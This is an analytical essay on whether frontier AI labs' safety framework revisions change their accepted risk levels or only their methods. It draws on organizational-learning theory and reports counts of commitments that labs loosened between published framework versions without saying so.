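# Do frontier AI labs revise their safety goals or only their safety methods?

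## Safety frameworks and the two kinds of organizational learning

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023, many of them have published a safety framework, which is a policy for managing the risk that such a model contributes to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The labs often revise these documents. A lab may do so because it has found a better way to reach the same level of safety, or because it now wants a different level. In the 1970s, two American scholars, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, developed a theory of organizational learning that distinguishes these two kinds of change.

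### What a framework contains

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Most start from a few risk areas, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other risks sooner. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intent). Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focuses more on insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

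Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds for these areas, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger a stated response. The companies run tests, which they call evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Seven of them also promise to draw out the model's full abilities during testing, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Eleven of the twelve companies promise safeguards for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run, and all twelve promise safeguards for the model in use, such as limits on who gets access. METR found that only nine frameworks include conditions for halting deployment if safeguards fall short, and only eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve companies said in advance that they would update their frameworks.

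Companies set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a model that gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Microsoft's "High" level is meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert with a novel one. Both thresholds are qualitative, so someone has to judge whether a model meets them. Microsoft defends this approach on the grounds that the science is young and qualitative thresholds are more flexible. xAI instead tied deployment to a number for a time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) records that the company would accept a model with a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. A numerical limit is easier to check, but that is little evidence that one in two is a sensible limit.

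### One commitment from test to decision

A safety framework works through if-then commitments. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must do something it could otherwise have skipped. OpenAI had to apply one of these commitments in 2026.

For each risk area, OpenAI starts with a threat model that describes specifically how severe harm could occur. An internal review group approves the threat model, and the company derives two capability thresholds from it. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

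OpenAI may build and keep a model that reaches the High threshold under suitable security controls, but promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have those safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The "then" half of the commitment now applied, so OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards even before considering release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI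 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

In the last step, someone at OpenAI has to judge whether the safeguards minimize the risk sufficiently. No test result settles this, and "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. If the answer is yes, work on the model continues; otherwise, the company has promised to hold the model back, even if that means delay and lost revenue.

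### From Seoul to twelve frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, the framework tied required safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024.

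Four days later the AI Seoul Summit opened, and the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), companies without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and to specify what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

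The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they publicly explained the changes and the reasons for them. The outcomes they promised are very general: to manage risks effectively, to be accountable and to be transparent. The thresholds and the promise not to deploy belong to the detailed approach, so they may change too. A signatory can therefore raise the amount of risk it calls tolerable and still comply with the Seoul text, as long as it publicly explains why.

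The French summit seems to have worked as a deadline. According to Zhu's corpus of every public version of the twelve frameworks, the South Korean company Naver published in June 2024 and the coding-model developer Magic in July. The other seven companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) all published between 3 and 17 February 2025. Ten of the twelve publishers were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, were still missing from METR's list in December 2025. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to the frameworks.

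The table gives the labelled versions from the six labs named at the start.

| Lab | Framework | Versions and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025); rewrite reported Aug 2026 |
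| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026); further changes reported Sep 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025); second edition (Feb 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |

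Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish lists of their framework versions, and the newest Anthropic entry is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other dates come from Zhu, whose corpus closed around the start of September 2026 and so would not contain a later version from Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Google has changed its framework since then. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that the company had added tracked tiers below its existing red lines. A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered two sets of capability levels, which is consistent with Rijo's account.

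The number of versions is a poor guide to how much a lab changed its safety policy. Anthropic amended one footnote for version 2.2 and rewrote the whole policy for version 3.0. Some edits also get no new number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same label.

### Error, and two ways to correct it

Argyris and Schön had a narrow idea of learning. Robinson's *Single and Double Loop Learning* explains that they defined it as the detection and correction of error, and an error as a mismatch between the intended and actual results of an action. If a lab finds that its tests missed a dangerous ability they were meant to catch, it has made an error in this sense, even if no one ever misused the model.

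People's intentions depend on what they are trying to protect. Argyris and Schön called the things people try to keep within acceptable limits "governing variables", according to the reference article *Chris Argyris*. Almost any action affects several of these variables and so forces a trade-off. For an AI lab, the obvious candidates are catastrophic risk, speed and revenue. Delaying a month to finish a safeguard lowers the risk but also slows the lab down and reduces its revenue.

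Single-loop learning corrects an error by changing the action while leaving the governing variables alone. Argyris and Schön's example was a thermostat, which turns the heat on when a room is too cold and off when it is too hot, without changing the temperature it is set to. Double-loop learning starts when someone asks whether that setting is right, or whether an empty room needs heating. In Argyris and Schön's 1978 definition, the correction then involves "modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives".

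Robinson gives a more human example. A supervisor wants to persuade an employee to do better work without upsetting him, so he praises most of the work and mentions the problem briefly at the end. The work doesn't improve. The supervisor could look for a smarter way to persuade the employee while protecting his feelings, which would be single-loop learning. Or he could ask whether he should be balancing persuasion and protection at all when he delivers bad news, which would question the governing variables themselves.

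The labs have given examples of single-loop learning, which improves methods without questioning goals. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and said it would track such gaps systematically. Double-loop learning would have required the company to ask something like whether tests of this quality could justify training a more capable model at all.

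The 1978 definition of double-loop learning includes changes to "policies", but only "underlying" ones. By "underlying", Argyris and Schön meant the norms and assumptions from which an organization's actions follow. A safety framework is a policy, but it contains a great deal of procedure alongside those norms and assumptions, so a minor correction to one would not count as double-loop learning.

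The term "double-loop learning" is also neutral. Argyris and Schön counted it as double-loop learning when an organization resolves a conflict between its norms by giving them new priorities or weights. A lab would qualify if it examined its record, concluded that it had put too much weight on caution, and then accepted more risk. Robinson warns against assuming that double-loop learning is always more valuable, since some errors require only better technique. For example, if a test missed something because nobody ran it properly, the lab should rerun it correctly.

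She also reports that double-loop learning is rare, because errors are hard to detect where outcomes are hard to measure, people notice what confirms their beliefs, and they avoid inquiries that might embarrass them. *Chris Argyris* quotes Amy Edmondson and Bertrand Moingeon, who went further in 1999 and called such learning "all but impossible in situations in which much is at stake". Frontier AI is surely such a situation. But the article also notes that Argyris and his associates did the vast majority of the research on the models behind this claim, so it is better to treat the rarity as a reasonable expectation than as a law. A lab that only adjusted its methods would be behaving like most organizations.

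### What organizations say and what they do

Argyris and Schön also warned against relying on people's accounts of their own behaviour. When asked how they would act in some situation, people give their espoused theory, the rules they say they follow. An observer has to infer their theory-in-use, the rules that actually govern their behaviour, from what they do. The two can differ even when nobody is lying. For example, a manager who rushes out of the office because he is bored with paperwork may tell colleagues, and perhaps himself, that a client has a crisis. Theories-in-use are mostly tacit, and few people could state their own.

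A published safety framework is espoused theory almost by definition. A lab's theory-in-use lies in its conduct, meaning which models it released, what test results it had when it released them, what it delayed, and what it spent on safeguards. Chris Argyris considers some gap between the two healthy because it gives people something to reflect on, as long as it does not grow too wide.

Argyris and Schön also held that an organization has learned something only when the discovery enters its memory, both in the shared descriptions that members consult ("maps") and in each member's own picture of the organization. Otherwise, only individuals have learned. A safety framework is a map in this sense. A safety researcher's insight can fail to reach the framework, and a lab can also revise its framework while its staff go on working as before.

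### The question

Suppose OpenAI finishes the rewrite Constantin describes and changes the commitment it applied to Astra. It might have replaced its cybersecurity tests or improved its monitoring while keeping the same limit on acceptable risk. It might instead have moved the threshold for Critical, or allowed development to continue with weaker safeguards because rivals were close behind. Or it might have only renamed categories and rearranged clauses, leaving the tests and the decision for a model like Astra unchanged. In each case, outsiders would see a new version with a new date.

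For each revision and each response to an error, we therefore need to establish whether the lab changed how much catastrophic risk it accepts, what it will give up to limit that risk, or the assumption it uses to justify either. If it changed none of these, we need to establish whether it changed its tests, safeguards, staffing or procedures, or only the framework's wording. We need to examine the lab's conduct separately in the same way, because a lab can start accepting more or less risk without changing its framework.

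## How to tell a changed goal from a changed method

A safety framework contains five decisions, each depending on the next: how the lab tests a model, which results should worry it, what it will do about those results, how much risk it accepts, and why it accepts that much. We classify a revision by the last decision on this list that it changes. We separately assess whether the lab showed the inquiry behind the change.

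### Five layers at an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Larkfield has a safety framework that covers biological weapons. Its test method is a trial in which forty volunteers with basic biology training work on laboratory planning tasks, half using Larkfield's newest model and half using only the web. The model crosses the capability threshold if the volunteers who use it complete twice as many critical steps as the others. The consequence is that Larkfield stops training the model and doesn't release it until an outside team has tried for 200 hours to get dangerous help past the safeguards and failed.

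The next layer beneath these rules is the accepted level of risk. Larkfield accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to a mass-casualty attack, a much more exact figure than real frameworks tend to give. The deepest layer is the assumptions that justify this figure. Larkfield believes that the medical benefits of its models are worth a risk that small, and that it is responsible for all the risk its models create, regardless of what other companies have released.

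Then a contractor finds a flaw in the test. A model that scored below the threshold gives much better help when someone splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. Larkfield could respond with any of these five revisions.

| Revision | Deepest layer changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Add split-up requests to the trial | Test method | Method |
| Raise the threshold from double to triple, because volunteers at the double level all failed at one indispensable step | Capability threshold | Method |
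| Let training continue on isolated machines, but stop it if the isolation fails an inspection | Consequence | Method |
| Accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, and cut the outside team's time to 20 hours | Accepted risk | Goal |
| Keep 1 in 10,000, but count only the risk that Larkfield's models add to what rivals' models already make possible | Justifying assumption | Goal |

Changes to thresholds and consequences need the most care, because the same edit can change the goal or only the method. If Larkfield raised its threshold from double to triple without the finding about the indispensable step, it would release models it used to hold back, with no reason to think them safer. It would be accepting more risk, even though the document still gave the figure of 1 in 10,000. Larkfield has promised to stop training if the isolation of its machines fails. If it had instead promised to continue while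 engineers repaired the isolation, it would no longer be willing to give up time for safety, and that is a change of goal.

The rule about rivals is a competitor clause, a provision that lets a lab base its safeguards or decisions on what other developers do. The rule doesn't change any number in the framework, but as rivals release more capable models, the baseline rises and Larkfield is allowed to release more dangerous models too. If every lab counted risk this way, none would be responsible for the risk they had in common.

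Goal-level changes can also make a policy stricter. Larkfield would be changing its goal if it moved to 1 in 100,000.

### Whether the lab showed its inquiry

Two different histories could lie behind Larkfield's move to 1 in 1,000. In one, Larkfield starts a review after the contractor's discovery. Its staff re-examine why the company chose 1 in 10,000, estimate how much delays have harmed patients, and set out the case for keeping the old figure, including objections from the company's own biosecurity team. They conclude that the old figure was too cautious, and Larkfield publishes the review. In the other, a release slips by two months, the sales department complains, and Larkfield publishes the new figure with a note about improved clarity.

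The new policy has the same wording in both histories, but only the published review is double-loop learning, which corrects an error by examining the goal. In the second history, the lab stopped funding the goal without anyone claiming to have found an error in it. A lab can therefore change its goals without double-loop learning.

To show that it held an inquiry, a lab has to identify the old goal or assumption, give the evidence that put it in doubt, and explain why it preferred the new one. A remark that the landscape has changed is not enough. A review written before the decision is better evidence than one written afterward, because people can write a justification for a decision they have already made. A lab may also hold a serious debate and publish none of it, so an empty record supports only the finding that the lab showed no inquiry, not that none took place.

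### Hall's three orders of change

Political scientists sort changes in government policy in a similar way. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, divided changes in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 into three orders, depending on which parts of the policy changed. In his example of help for the elderly poor, the goal is to relieve their poverty, the instrument is a pension, and the setting is the size of the pension.

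A first-order change alters only the settings of existing policy instruments. The Treasury did this at least once a year when it adjusted the budget in light of how the economy had responded to the previous budget. A second-order change introduces new instruments for the same goals. In 1974–75, public spending rose by £4.9 billion more than published plans accounted for, and Treasury officials responded with "cash limits", which capped departments' spending in pounds instead of planning it by volume. A third-order change also reorders the goals. After Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979, inflation replaced unemployment as the government's main concern, and monetary policy replaced taxing and spending as its main tool.

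Both parties would have said they wanted low inflation and high employment, so Hall looks at the "hierarchy of goals", meaning which goal takes priority when they conflict. This distinction is useful for AI labs because no lab is likely to delete safety from its list of aims, but a lab may well change which other aims safety outranks.

Hall's history also shows why we cannot classify a clause by its wording alone. The Labour government experimented with targets for the money supply in 1976–77, before Thatcher made them central to policy. Hall treats Labour's targets as an improvised adjustment, because its ministers still held themselves responsible for unemployment. The Conservatives used much the same instrument to serve a different ranking of goals.

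Hall's scheme fits Larkfield imperfectly. Larkfield's new trial and new threshold resemble changes in settings, and the isolated machines resemble a new instrument. But Hall's orders are nested, so a third-order change alters settings, instruments and goals together. Larkfield's competitor clause would change the goal but leave the tests and safeguards as they were, so a scheme that recognizes a changed goal only when all three change would miss it.

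Hall found that the smaller changes did not add up to the larger, third-order change. Officials made the smaller changes within a fairly closed circle and could have continued for years. The third-order change began with events the old theory could not explain, above all inflation and unemployment rising together. Policy failures followed, authority moved from the Treasury to politicians and the press, and voters decided the matter. Hall's case covers only one country and one field of policy, but it is a reason to doubt that a lab that keeps improving its tests will eventually revise its goals as a result.

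Hall also defends calling this process learning, even though Thatcher took up monetarism partly to use against her opponents, because people can seek power and try to solve a real problem at the same time. By that reasoning, a lab with a commercial motive can still be learning. So can a lab that reaches a bad conclusion, since Hall points out that governments can learn the wrong lessons.

### Where to stop the chain of means and ends

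The line between goals and methods may look arbitrary, because every goal serves some larger one. Larkfield's pause is meant to keep risk low, and keeping risk low is a way to keep people alive. If Larkfield describes its purpose as making AI go well for humanity, it can call any revision a change of method. It could even drop the pause, arguing that a lab loses its influence over how AI goes when it stops.

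Someone has to choose where to draw the line between goal and method. Drawing it at catastrophic risk makes sense because people outside the lab bear that risk, and because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments made their promises about it. We can then ask whether a lab that accepted only the old level of risk, and had the same evidence, would have made each revision. Such a lab might replace a pause with isolated machines if they protected people equally well, but it would not drop the pause merely because a rival was about to release something.

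The argument about influence still deserves consideration, because a careful lab that stops might hand the lead to a careless one, which could make the world more dangerous. A lab that accepts this argument has changed its assumption about when extra risk is justified, so the change is goal-level whether or not the argument is sound. Readers who would draw the line between goals and methods at a higher level can still see which layer changed. When a lab says that a new safeguard is as good as the old pause but publishes nothing that lets outsiders check, the revision should stay unclassified.

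### How rarely organizations question their goals

Argyris and Schön expected double-loop learning to be rare because nearly everyone they studied acted on rules they called Model I: stay in control, win, avoid bad feeling and appear rational. Most of these people said they believed in Model II, which values accurate information and free choice. Groups that act on Model I develop defensive routines, habits that spare everyone embarrassment and keep awkward questions from being raised.

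Other researchers have found something similar. *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023) reviewed 128 studies published between 1974 and 2021. In one of these, Mazur and colleagues recorded 504 attempts by employees to improve their work and classed 26 of them, about 5%, as double-loop. Stavropoulou and colleagues examined 35 papers on hospital incident-reporting systems and found evidence of single-loop learning in 33.

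Deliberate attempts to get organizations to question their assumptions and goals have often disappointed. Vashdi and colleagues adapted the Israeli Air Force's debriefings for surgical teams. The pilots' debriefings are supposed to correct errors from a single mission and also question the assumptions behind them, but the surgical teams mostly corrected errors. One obstacle was that the procedure did not normally require them to report to hospital executives, who could have changed those assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues followed a company as it began reporting its social and environmental results alongside its profits, and saw little sign that this changed its values or mission.

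These findings rest on poor measurements. Caceres Auqui and Furlan found no agreement on how to detect double-loop learning, and almost none of the 45 studies devoted to measuring it explained how the measure followed from the concept. Twenty-four of the 45 relied on surveys alone, and only five included observation of what people did. Researchers also disagree on the definition. Of 24 mainly theoretical studies, eight required only a change in thinking and two only a change in behaviour, while Argyris and Schön required both. The 5% figure is therefore a rough indication from one setting and is unsuitable as a base rate for AI labs.

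### Learning from rocket failures

A disaster might teach an organization what routine reporting does not. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the history of orbital launches to test whether organizations learn more from failure or success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% from a success.

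Madsen and Desai also found that organizations learned little from near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) compares two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission went ahead and hardly anyone followed up. When insulation broke off Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. NASA then suspended flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Much of the bad news at an AI lab resembles the Atlantis flight, since a test can miss a dangerous ability without anyone getting hurt.

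There is a serious statistical problem with this kind of research, however. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that use roughly this equation:

chance of failure = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far)

A negative value of c is supposed to show learning from failure. The article simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could occur, and the equation still produced a significant negative c. If the attempts are grouped by the number of earlier failures, every group except the last must end in a failure, because a failure starts the next group. Failure therefore always follows a run of successes within each group, so the equation wrongly estimates that successes make failure more likely, and its estimate for past failures takes the opposite sign. Running totals also make the usual significance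 test unreliable. In the simulations, chance results looked significant about half the time, when they should have done so 5% of the time.

The authors then used a better method on about 111,600 American liver transplants to test whether a death affected the operations soon after it. When a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day too. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure. They acknowledge that this does not refute the launch study. Their method looks back over at most ten operations, so it could miss slower learning, and a lost rocket probably prompts a bigger investigation than a death in surgery. But the result does leave the contrast between 89% and 34% weakly supported.

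Even if the launch results are right, they show that organizations got better at reaching orbit, which was already their goal. A company can improve its success rate for decades without asking whether it should launch at all. Likewise, if an AI lab has fewer incidents after a bad one, that shows its methods improved, but we would need other evidence to tell whether its goals changed.

### Caution that wears off

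Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler came closer to measuring goals. In their 2015 paper, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, they used NASA's two shuttle accidents to develop a theory and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies, or 33%, had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Such an error could lead, for example, to the drug being withdrawn from the market or getting a new boxed warning on its label.

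After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. They also ran more drug tests and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution later faded, which the researchers attribute to staff turnover, complacency after a quiet period, reorganization, pressure from investors and new executives. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company giving equal attention to safety and its other aims.

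Patent applications are an indirect measure of priorities, and a company that has just lost a drug may file fewer because it has less money. Still, companies seem to have changed the weight they gave to safety and then changed it back, which they could have done without examining the goal itself. A lab that tightens its rules after an incident may be following the same cycle, so we have to check its conduct again a year or two later, when attention to the incident has faded.

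### How NASA came to accept more risk

An organization can also start accepting more risk without revising any rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, called O-rings, had shown problems on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added a heat-resistant putty to the seals. The repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA gradually came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the final launch, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe.

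Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People explain away an unexpected result, then judge the next one against it. She first looked for managers who had broken the rules, as the presidential commission had described. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". Engineers and managers had together come to see the situation as one in which they could carry on.

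She also pointed to what she called structural secrecy. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, knowledge was scattered among separate parts of NASA, and each part's tendency towards secrecy made this worse. People who might have objected to the growing risk could not see all of it.

At Larkfield, the equivalent might start with a trial in which volunteers do slightly better than double. Staff decide that the sample was small, repeat the trial and get a lower number. After this has happened four times, everyone knows that a result just over double will lead to another trial. The real threshold is now higher than the published one, although nobody decided to raise it.

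Vaughan studied one disaster, and she chose it knowing how it ended. Many programmes may tolerate odd results for years without harm, so we cannot learn from this case how often normalization leads to catastrophe. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA volume from 2006, applies the same ideas to the foam that struck Columbia, but it also notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the Columbia investigators' report, so this second case is hardly independent confirmation.

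### Policies that stay separate from the work

At NASA, practice drifted while people believed they were following the rules. Some organizations have a more settled gap between policy and practice, which sociologists call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in 1977, arguing that organizations often adopt formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, and that following those structures closely would get in the way of the work. So the organization keeps the structure for outsiders to see and lets its staff work as they see fit. It also avoids close inspection, which might reveal how little the structure has to do with the work.

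Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization theorist, took this further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). Organizations face groups that want incompatible things, and they can satisfy one with what they say, another with what they decide and a third with what they do. On this view, strong words may even replace action, because they relieve the pressure to act. Brunsson thought such inconsistency could help an organization survive demands it could never meet all at once, and he did not see it mainly as a moral failing.

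Decoupling matters for our test because a stricter policy then no longer implies greater caution, as it usually would. Suppose Larkfield never lets its biology trial delay a release. It can then tighten the threshold every year while giving up almost nothing, and receive praise each time. We would record a series of goal-level changes in the framework, even though Larkfield accepted the same amount of risk in practice.

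A gap counts as decoupling only if it lasts, however. A lab that has just adopted a demanding rule may need months to hire people and build the tests. Evidence against decoupling would include a lab accepting a costly delay that its policy required, or inviting outsiders to inspect its records. Refusing inspection may be a sign of decoupling, but a lab may also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its safeguards from attackers.

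### What documents can establish

The most basic difficulty with studying frameworks is that, because of decoupling, a lab's real governing variables may differ from the ones it professes. Caceres Auqui and Furlan apply this point to written material when they criticize a study that looked for double-loop learning in posts on a local government's Facebook page. They argue that text alone cannot show what people believed or how they behaved.

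This objection limits what we can conclude from a framework, but comparing two versions can still show that a lab's professed goal has changed. This matters because outsiders rely on these promises and can hold a lab to them. To say that the goal in use changed, we need evidence of the lab's conduct. To call the change double-loop learning in Argyris and Schön's full sense, we need evidence of the inquiry and of different behaviour afterwards.

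Most conduct is uninformative, because a lab with strict goals and a lab with loose ones would usually do the same thing. We learn nothing, for example, when Larkfield releases a model that scores far below its threshold. We learn more when the old rule and the new one lead to different decisions. Suppose Larkfield raises its threshold from double to triple in June. It would have held back a model that scores two and a half under the old rule, and may release it under the new one. If it releases such a model in July, the revision has changed what it does. If it had already released one in April, the June revision only recorded an earlier change, and we should look for the inquiry that preceded the April release.

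## Counts of what changed between published versions

Larkfield's framework had one rule at each layer, so it was easy to see what a revision changed. Real frameworks contain dozens of commitments, and a lab can change most of them at once. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore compared successive versions one commitment at a time. Zhu counted how many commitments changed, and recorded whether they became stricter or looser and whether a reader could have learned of the changes from the company's own account of the revision.

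By September 2026, seven of the twelve companies had revised their frameworks under a new version label, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs. Five of the other seven are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. The figures below also omit Google DeepMind's first revision, from version 1.0 to 2.0.

### How the study counts changes

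In this study, a commitment is any statement that the company will do, aims to do or may do something. A plain description of the company's practice counts as a firm promise. Definitions and descriptions of the risks do not count as commitments.

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a separate document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments. The twelve pairs of versions produced 710 records, of which 480 were material changes, meaning they altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

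Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewriting a sentence that still says "will" is not. If a company promises to test for several abilities "including" cyberattacks, deleting cyberattacks is material because it narrows the promise, but deleting them is not material if the company mentions them only as an example. When an edit makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counts the commitment as weakened.

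The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post. A change counts as announced if the account identifies the commitment, or a group that includes it, and the direction of the change. It counts as partially announced if the account names the commitment or its group but not how it changed. For instance, Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" when the company went from discussing its framework every six months to at least every twelve. A change counts as silent if the account names neither the commitment nor its group.

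The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two forms, because a partial announcement can count as a failure or not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework, whose beta version contained 41 commitments. It left nine materially unchanged, strengthened two, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 30. It also added ten new ones, which makes 42 material changes. OpenAI's account of the revision included a changelog with twelve items. Zhu judged that a reader of this account could identify 18 of the changes, would get a partial indication of 14, and would miss 10. The strict rate counts both the missed and the partially indicated changes, which gives (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only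 the missed ones, which gives 10 / 42, or 24%.

### Most edits to old promises loosened them

The table gives Zhu's counts for all twelve pairs. "Loosened" covers commitments that the company weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
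| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to second edition | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI 10 Feb to 20 Feb 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI Feb to Aug 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
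| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

Zhu reports that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them. (The rows above add up to 307, which leaves the share the same.) Leaving out any one company keeps the share between 67% and 78%. The 230 include 54 mixed edits, and the share is 70% without them.

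The 75% leaves out the 173 new commitments. If we counted them all as tightenings, loosened commitments would make up only 48% of the 480 material changes. That understates the loosening, because the new commitments include sentences about what a company "may" do. About a third of them (57) also came from Meta's 2026 revision alone. But the 75% may overstate the loosening. If a lab replaced ten old rules with ten better ones that were too different to match to the old, it would appear to have loosened everything it changed.

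The count also gives every commitment the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as reviewing the framework less often. The figures show that labs usually loosened the promises they edited, but not whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

### What readers of the companies' accounts would miss

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the company. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Zhu puts the margin of uncertainty for each rate at about five percentage points either way. The rates differ because only the strict reading counts partial announcements as silent. In these cases, the company's account identified the right group of commitments but didn't say how they had changed.

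These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rates also depend on the unit counted. One changelog line about a section with five changed commitments may fail to identify all five. When Zhu counted changed sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

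On the strict reading, 70% of loosened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of tightened ones. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So the companies pointed readers to loosened commitments about as often as to tightened ones, but were more likely to leave out what had changed when they loosened one.

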